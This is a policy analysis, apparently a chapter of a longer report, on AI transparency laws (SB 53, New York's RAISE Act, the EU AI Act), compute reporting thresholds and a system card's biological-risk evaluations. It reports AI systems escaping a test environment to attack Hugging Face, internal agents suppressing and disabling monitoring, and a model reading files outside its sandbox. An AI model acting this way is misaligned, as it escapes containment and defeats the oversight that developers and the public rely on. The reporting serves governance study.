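Under both state laws, a large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and how it manages risk from models it uses internally. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, a difference that might matter in court. In both states, the company rather than the government chooses the thresholds and safeguards.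 The company must then follow its framework, and it breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about having done so, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

This arrangement lets rivals see a promise backed by a legal penalty, which voluntary frameworks lacked. In the earlier example of two competing companies, Birch's framework could make Alder more confident that Birch is taking care. But a company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make a vague one, which would do little to reassure rivals. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Birch could therefore follow lower standards for up to a month while Alder still relied on the old framework.

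Developers must publish the model report by the time they release the model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

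Smaller developers must also report serious incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states name only large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell yet could train a frontier model and publish almost nothing about its risks, and these laws would not fine it even if it published nothing. The revenue test misses such a company, which Anthropic's suggested spending test would have covered. This is a weakness for race dynamics, because an established developer may worry most about the newcomer whose precautions it cannot see. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models fall outside the definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but a company that retrains a model heavily may fall within it, since further training counts towards the threshold.

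The fines are small even for the largest companies. A developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large in California, would be fined at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue for one violation. Han and colleagues' model of developers racing in pairs suggests that such fines will not deter a company that believes it is close to a decisive prize. The laws probably depend more on embarrassment, and on lawyers' habit of avoiding any violation, than on the fines.

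By default, developers send quarterly summaries of what they learn about the risks of their internal models, and only state officials receive them. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change. Both states exempt these summaries and the incident reports from their public records laws. The public will get yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

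Whether or not lawmakers intended it, this division limits the risk that disclosure will spur rivals to try to catch up. Rivals read about a model's capabilities at release, when they could start testing it themselves anyway, and they never see the filings about unreleased models. But without those filings, they also get no reassurance about how carefully a competitor is using those models.

New York's law differs from California's in a few ways that could become more important. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has happened, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its conclusions. To operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must have a current statement of who owns them, renewed every two years, and they pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can also write regulations, including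 new requirements to report or publish information. California gave no agency that power, and its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, beginning in January 2027.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law restores the yearly independent audit that California and New York had dropped (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit and framework duties do not begin until January 2028.

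### The European duties

The EU's rules also cover smaller developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

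If a model poses systemic risk, the Act requires its provider to go beyond disclosure and evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the default compute threshold, or of learning that it will. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the EU covers more models and can learn about some of them before release.

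The Code of Practice adds detail to the Act's general requirements. Signatories send the AI Office their full safety framework and, for each new model, a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

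In Europe, the full filings are confidential, and summaries are published only under certain conditions. Competitors therefore learn less from a European filing than from a Californian one, but regulators learn much more. This suits legislators who trust the regulator and worry that disclosure would help rivals catch up. It does little for a company that wants to know whether its competitors are being careful.

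These duties carried no fines for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned other matters, especially a delay to the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue is $600 million, far more than any penalty in the American laws.

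### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The confidential filings are harder to track, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first summary of incidents until January 2027. The published documents soon led to a dispute.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act independently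 over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because both documents were public and could be compared. To that extent the law worked. But the case depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. OpenAI had written the rule, was the first to judge whether it applied, and was the only party that knew exactly which safeguards were in place. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

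The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment inside OpenAI. This is close to what SB 53's drafters feared, but it triggered no duty to report. OpenAI itself announced the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain the gap. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the risk must be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model deceiving its own developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A break-in at a third party's servers that injures nobody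 can easily fall outside all four categories. New York copied the definition word for word, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped. The European Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks, seems a better fit.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. The legislative session was in its last days, and Politico reported that the changes might not pass in time. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That motive is possible, but the proposal addressed a real gap and would have bound OpenAI first.

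Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and reports an allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both grounds are far older than SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case.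 The older law let the state seek OpenAI's profits and a court order to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides for a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

Much of the evidence in the lawsuit comes from OpenAI. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta complains that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" hides the full extent of the danger.

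Other companies' lawyers will probably notice how useful those voluntary reports were to the plaintiff. If reporting problems exposes a company to lawsuits it could avoid by staying silent, a company under competitive pressure will report less. The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for would have to overcome that incentive. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, because when every developer must report the same incidents, an honest one no longer stands out as the only one with a problem.

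### Disclosure bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want a federal law that imposes these duties and no others. Representative Don Beyer sponsors such a bill in the House. An earlier bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which he introduced with Representative Anna Eshoo in 2023, would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and how they train their models.

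On 24 September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a disclosure bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's requirements on certain AI companies. The commission already polices deceptive business practices, so it has more experience checking whether companies do what they tell the public than judging whether a test for biological weapons risk is sound.

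A federal disclosure law might change less than its supporters hope, at least for developers that already comply with the state laws. Those companies sell the same models throughout the country, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard. Congress could still add a national regulator and duties that do not depend on the politics of three states.

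Other federal proposals go further than disclosure. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require reporting and third-party audits (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought it unlikely to get out of committee. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one.

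### Federal preemption

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would override certain state AI laws, and so would the Senate negotiators' bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law, and also to contracts between developers and federal agencies where the two strictly conflict. The contract exception may apply more often as the government buys more AI.

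A White House executive order from late 2025 aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to the privacy association IAPP. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt these laws, and Cooley advised companies that SB 53 and RAISE would both stand until Congress or the courts decided otherwise.

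Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized", which describes their disclosure requirements better than Levi and colleagues' view of the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". A company can write one framework and one model report for California and New York, and it can meet both states' incident deadlines by meeting New York's. Most of the remaining differences are extra duties, such as the Illinois audit, and they do not contradict one another. This weakens the usual argument for preemption, that developers cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. The argument would become stronger if New York's office used its power to write new rules and other states did the same.

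California and New York can also each designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to their own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's duty to report incidents. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for the process by which compatible state laws develop into a national one. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's dealings with the California bill, said this "seems kinda like normal federalism". Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, was harsher about the industry as a whole, writing that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

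The effect of preemption on the race depends on what replaces the state laws. Under a federal statute with equal or stronger duties, each company would know at least as much about its rivals as before. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, companies would go back to voluntary reports, and any of them could stop publishing as soon as a competitor did.

### Compelled speech

In December 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects speakers from being forced to speak. It also argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets, which it considers a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj calls AB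 2013 modest on its face but thinks the case is worth following, because other companies could bring the same arguments against later transparency laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued, and both have posted their summaries.

In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, while xAI's case against it continues. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported that the company had not made the showing it needed at this stage. A company that wants a law suspended before trial must normally show that it is likely to win. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quoted the judge as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than that standard requires.

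xAI took the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, where supporters of the law filed briefs in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about how these systems work, and that disclosure lets people make informed decisions as consumers and as citizens. The main legal reply, which a brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) develops, is that a description of a product's training data is commercial speech. Courts would then apply the lenient test from *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court decision of 1985 about lawyers' advertisements. Under that test a government may require a business to state facts about what it sells if the facts are uncontroversial, the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and the burden is not excessive. If the speech is not commercial, the state has to meet a much stricter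 test that few laws survive.

SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge, because it expressly allows developers to redact trade secrets, but it may be more vulnerable on free speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled against California in two cases in 2024, one about a law that made social media companies explain how they define hate speech and disinformation, and one about a law that made websites assess how their content might harm children. In both, the judges objected that the state was demanding opinions on contested subjects. A model's release date and the number of FLOP in its training run are facts, but a summary of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe is partly a judgement, so a developer could argue that the state has no right to make it give that opinion. California could answer that SB 53 lets the company choose its own thresholds and methods and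 punishes it only for departing from them or misleading people about them, which is closer to a rule against false advertising.

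## Reporting large training runs

California and New York use the size of a training run to decide which developers must comply with their laws, but neither state requires developers to announce a run. The European Union requires this, and the US federal government began requiring it in 2024. This disclosure can come earlier than any other because a developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before the model exists.

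### Calculating the size of a run

The duty to report usually depends on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which it applies. To find out whether a planned run will cross the threshold, a developer can start from its hardware. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* a chip's maximum number of operations per second, and *U* the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a maximum of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 30,000 such chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹. They need about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are realistic, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI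 models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days.

A developer can also start from the design of the model. Many language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore also comes to 10²⁶ FLOP.

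Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's compute total must include pre-training (the long first stage), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of any private synthetic data. If the developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps only the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests, or for exploratory research that only informs staff, does not count. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that takes 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold.

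### Giving notice in Europe

A developer planning a model for the EU market should make this estimate before the main training run begins. The Commission reasons that by then the developer has set aside the computing power and so knows roughly how much it will use. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, stating the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track its actual use and notify the Commission once it expects to exceed the threshold. The early estimate matters because a large run crosses the threshold quickly. The 30,000 chips in the example would take less than ten days.

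The developer may use forecasts of test scores to argue in its notice that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It cannot escape the extra duties by promising safeguards, and those duties apply while the European Commission considers the argument. The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts, as its *General FAQ* acknowledges.

### The American duty and its revocation

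President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing very capable models or intended to. The companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the trained models' parameters and how they were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

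The order also required owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report each cluster's location and computing power. The 30,000 chips in the example fall well short of that threshold, so the government would have learned of their training run only through the reporting requirement for models. The department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

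The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting requirement in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company that reported something in one quarter would have to file for the next seven, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new. The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds, and that they would spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on their answers.

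The proposed rule would have covered far fewer models than the European duty but required more information about each. It could also have given earlier warning, since a 96-day run might have appeared in a report about nine months before the run ended.

The order's reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. Its purpose was not to slow the race. The bureau wanted to know whether models were safe and secure enough for military suppliers to use, and whether the government needed to "stimulate development" of them. Officials could have used the same report to ask for more safety testing or to argue that the country needed to develop AI faster.

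President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. According to IAPP, the revocation halted both the rulemaking and the requirement to give the government safety test results. The quarterly routine never took effect, so there is no evidence of how officials would have used it.

### What a developer could share before it starts

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks before and during training. They also promised to be open about how they did this, and to give trusted bodies such as their home governments details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed eight kinds of information that this could cover in practice.

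| Information | What it would help governments do | Objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Prepare testers, cyber defences and public services | Rivals may change their release plans |
| Expected FLOP | See whether the run will cross a threshold | Hints at performance and costs |
| Training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences | Judge specific dangers | Rivals learn about valuable data |
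| Expected capability and level of risk | Prepare for new dangers | Hints at performance and costs |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Check that the company is watching for surprises | May expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing clusters | Confirm that nobody is conducting a large run in secret | Hints at costs, and may attract attacks |
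| Security measures | Find companies that need help | Details would help attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Check afterwards whether the company kept its word | Very little |

Companies would report to two groups, the public and trusted actors. On security, Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the government the details. For most other items, Belfield says only that the commercial cost must be weighed against the public benefit, which leaves the hardest decisions open. Belfield argues that reporting would add little burden, because a company planning such an expensive run must already have all this information.

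The testing plan is the item most likely to reassure a rival, because it is more about how a developer will act than about what its model can do. If Birch promises, before training starts, to give outside testers eight weeks, it commits before the pressure to release builds up, and Alder can later check whether Birch kept the promise.

Belfield also points out that the figures can be checked against one another. At the speed assumed earlier, 30,000 chips can perform only about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 40 days, so a company that reported a 10²⁶ FLOP run with that many chips in that time would need to explain the discrepancy. Such checks can expose inconsistent figures but not a consistent set of false ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

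Rivals could use published training figures to estimate a model's size. If a company publishes that it will use 10²⁶ FLOP and 20 trillion tokens, anyone can divide the FLOP by six times the number of tokens and estimate that a dense model will have about 830 billion parameters. That indicates what the model will cost to run, and so what the company might charge for it. This is a good reason to give officials all the figures and the public only some of them.

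### Whether compute still predicts capability

Reporting training compute gives useful warning only if bigger runs produce more capable models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69. At the frontier, they attributed 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance to compute. On those figures, an official who knew the size of every planned run could have predicted fairly well which developer was about to take the lead.

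For the full set of models, however, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation. General improvements in methods also reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. At that ratio, a run of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold, could match one of 10²⁶. Differences in efficiency mattered most among smaller models, and some of the spread probably comes from models specialised for other tasks.

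The estimate for the frontier relies heavily on two models, the best from the beginning of the period and the best from the end. The later one was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its successor, GPT-5, followed within months and probably took less training compute but did better on many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, credits new methods of reinforcement learning, which it estimates let a developer cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. Both the European guidelines and the proposed American rule count reinforcement learning towards the total, but one FLOP of it could now add far more capability than one FLOP of pre-training.

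Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used a smaller model partly because competition left it no time to apply the new methods to a larger one. If so, race dynamics pushed the company towards a kind of progress that is poorly measured by a compute threshold. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, with OpenAI returning to larger runs for GPT-6 once it had learned to use the new methods at scale.

Researchers can still predict capability from compute if they allow for such changes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the performance a developer can reach with a given pre-training budget after all later training, and tests estimates based on older models against newer ones. A regulator could likewise use reported FLOP to estimate a range of likely capabilities, which would need regular revision.

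A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It forecast about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favoured compute thresholds because only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, but that argument weakens every year the threshold stays fixed.

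One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that would cover any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest so far. If the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers need to know the threshold, and they could use it to calculate the size of the largest run. A regulator could avoid revealing this by basing the threshold only on models already released.

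### What the count leaves out

Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The European guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model with a trillion parameters and has it write a trillion tokens of text. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. The company then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model's official total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold, although it learned from a model trained with twenty times the threshold amount. If the same company made both, the Commission would already know about the larger one. But a competitor can also collect a model's answers through its public service. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account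 for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

Thresholds also exclude inference, the computation used to run a finished model. Many models now do better on hard problems when given more computing power, so a developer can add some of a model's capability after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. The omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

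Most research happens outside the large runs. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimated that the final training of released models took only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 23 and 12 per cent. The rest of the spending included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and experiments use chips less efficiently, but reports about large runs clearly miss most of the work that leads up to them.

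Reporting thresholds based on the size of a training run leave a serious gap for anyone worried about AI research automation. AI systems could run thousands of small experiments and find a much better training method without any run exceeding the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a model that benefits from such a discovery should count as large because a large model made the discovery. They doubt that legislators can answer questions like this clearly enough, or quickly enough as methods change.

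A FLOP count does not reveal the purpose of a run either. The same 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a video generator or a model meant to replace research staff, and these would affect the race very differently. The lower American threshold for biological data was an attempt to account for purpose, and Belfield's item on training data would help. For research automation, though, a regulator would probably have to ask how the developer plans to use the model.

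Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models, for example any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. This would cover a company's experiments, distilled models and internal use without anyone having to define training compute. But a regulator couldn't tell from annual spending that a particular model was coming. It could use spending to decide which companies must report, and still require them to give notice of large runs.

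By the end of 2025, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP was no longer a major commitment for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, roughly half of it for research and development. If all of that half could be used for one run at the speed in the earlier example, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four days.

### Advance notice as a signal to rivals

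The American proposal would have kept companies' reports confidential, so they could not have provoked or reassured rivals. Published reports would do some of both. Belfield notes that companies may fear competitors will change their plans to beat an announced date. Competitors could have a long warning, but Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, so a developer is unlikely to start a run much earlier than that before its planned finish.

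Suppose Alder announces a training run that will end in June. Its rival Birch may not have enough chips to match the run by then, and Mertens and colleagues doubt that any company can stay in the lead for long without better access to computing power than its rivals. But Birch can quickly release a model it has almost finished, and the easiest way to do so before June is to cut short the remaining tests. The announcement also suggests that Alder's smaller experiments went well, since a company is unlikely to commit so many chips otherwise.

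Emery and colleagues' model implies that the effect depends on the gap between the companies. If Alder's run is ten times the size of anything Birch can afford, Birch may stop trying to win by rushing. If the two runs are about equal, both companies have more reason to cut corners. They may also misjudge the gap, because compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took more training compute than the better model that followed it, so a rival watching only FLOP would have been more alarmed by GPT-4.5.

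Companies trying to slow down together might benefit more from knowing that a competitor is not planning a large run. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* needed timely news of this kind. The quarterly confirmations in the American proposal would have provided something close to it, but only to the government. If companies published those confirmations, or let a body they all trusted vouch for them, a competitor could learn within a few months that a rival had no large run under way, but not whether the rival's AI systems were conducting thousands of smaller ones.

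## Publishing evaluation results and risk assessments

Evaluations measure a model's ability more directly than the size of its training run does. But when Birch publishes the results in a model report, its rival Alder sees only the result of a long series of decisions that Birch made almost entirely itself.

### From a virology test to a published judgement

Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 is more than 200 pages long and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. The card's results on biological weapons show how a developer turns a test score into a public statement about risk.

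Anthropic's safety framework sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic effects. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Both thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so Anthropic had to choose tests to represent them and a benchmark for each test.

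| Threshold | Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long tasks on planning how to acquire a virus | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| CB-1 | Designing DNA that passes the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |
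| CB-2 | Analysing and designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | The 75th percentile |
| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised protein model | The protein model's score |

Staff then have to draw out the model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous requests scores badly however much it knows, so Anthropic took several of the CB-1 scores from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version refused occasionally. Scores also depend on time and computing budgets. For the RNA task, each model first had two hours and a million tokens. In another condition, the models had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an older model, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A developer that tested only under the first condition could report lower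 scores without writing anything false.

Small changes in the test software can also affect a score. Anthropic had recently updated the program that runs the virology questions, and the update reversed the order of two earlier models. Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but Mythos 5.1 passed the benchmark on one of the long virology tasks by only 0.01.

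Passing a benchmark has no automatic consequence. Anthropic concluded from the CB-1 tests that the model may have reached the CB-1 threshold, and applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. The model also passed the benchmarks in both CB-2 tests, but the company decided that it had not reached CB-2, giving more weight to reports from people who had used the model. Biology experts who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that its plans were too optimistic until somebody challenged them.

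A planning exercise gave a less reassuring result. Teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with plant-disease specialists from that of teams without them, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. A cautious reader might therefore put the model closer to CB-2 than Anthropic did. Anthropic's conclusion is still reasonable, because the threshold concerns the world's best specialists and the company had already restricted the model's help with biology more tightly than it did for weaker models. However, the scores did not settle the question, so Anthropic's staff decided it by applying a threshold that the company itself had written.

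The card contains much less evidence about AI research automation, the danger most closely connected to the race. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of research ability because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it had redacted from its August risk report. Readers learn that Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this, but they cannot check the figures.

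Anthropic also published several facts that reflect badly on it, although California's SB 53 would have allowed a much shorter document. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment.

### How much companies publish

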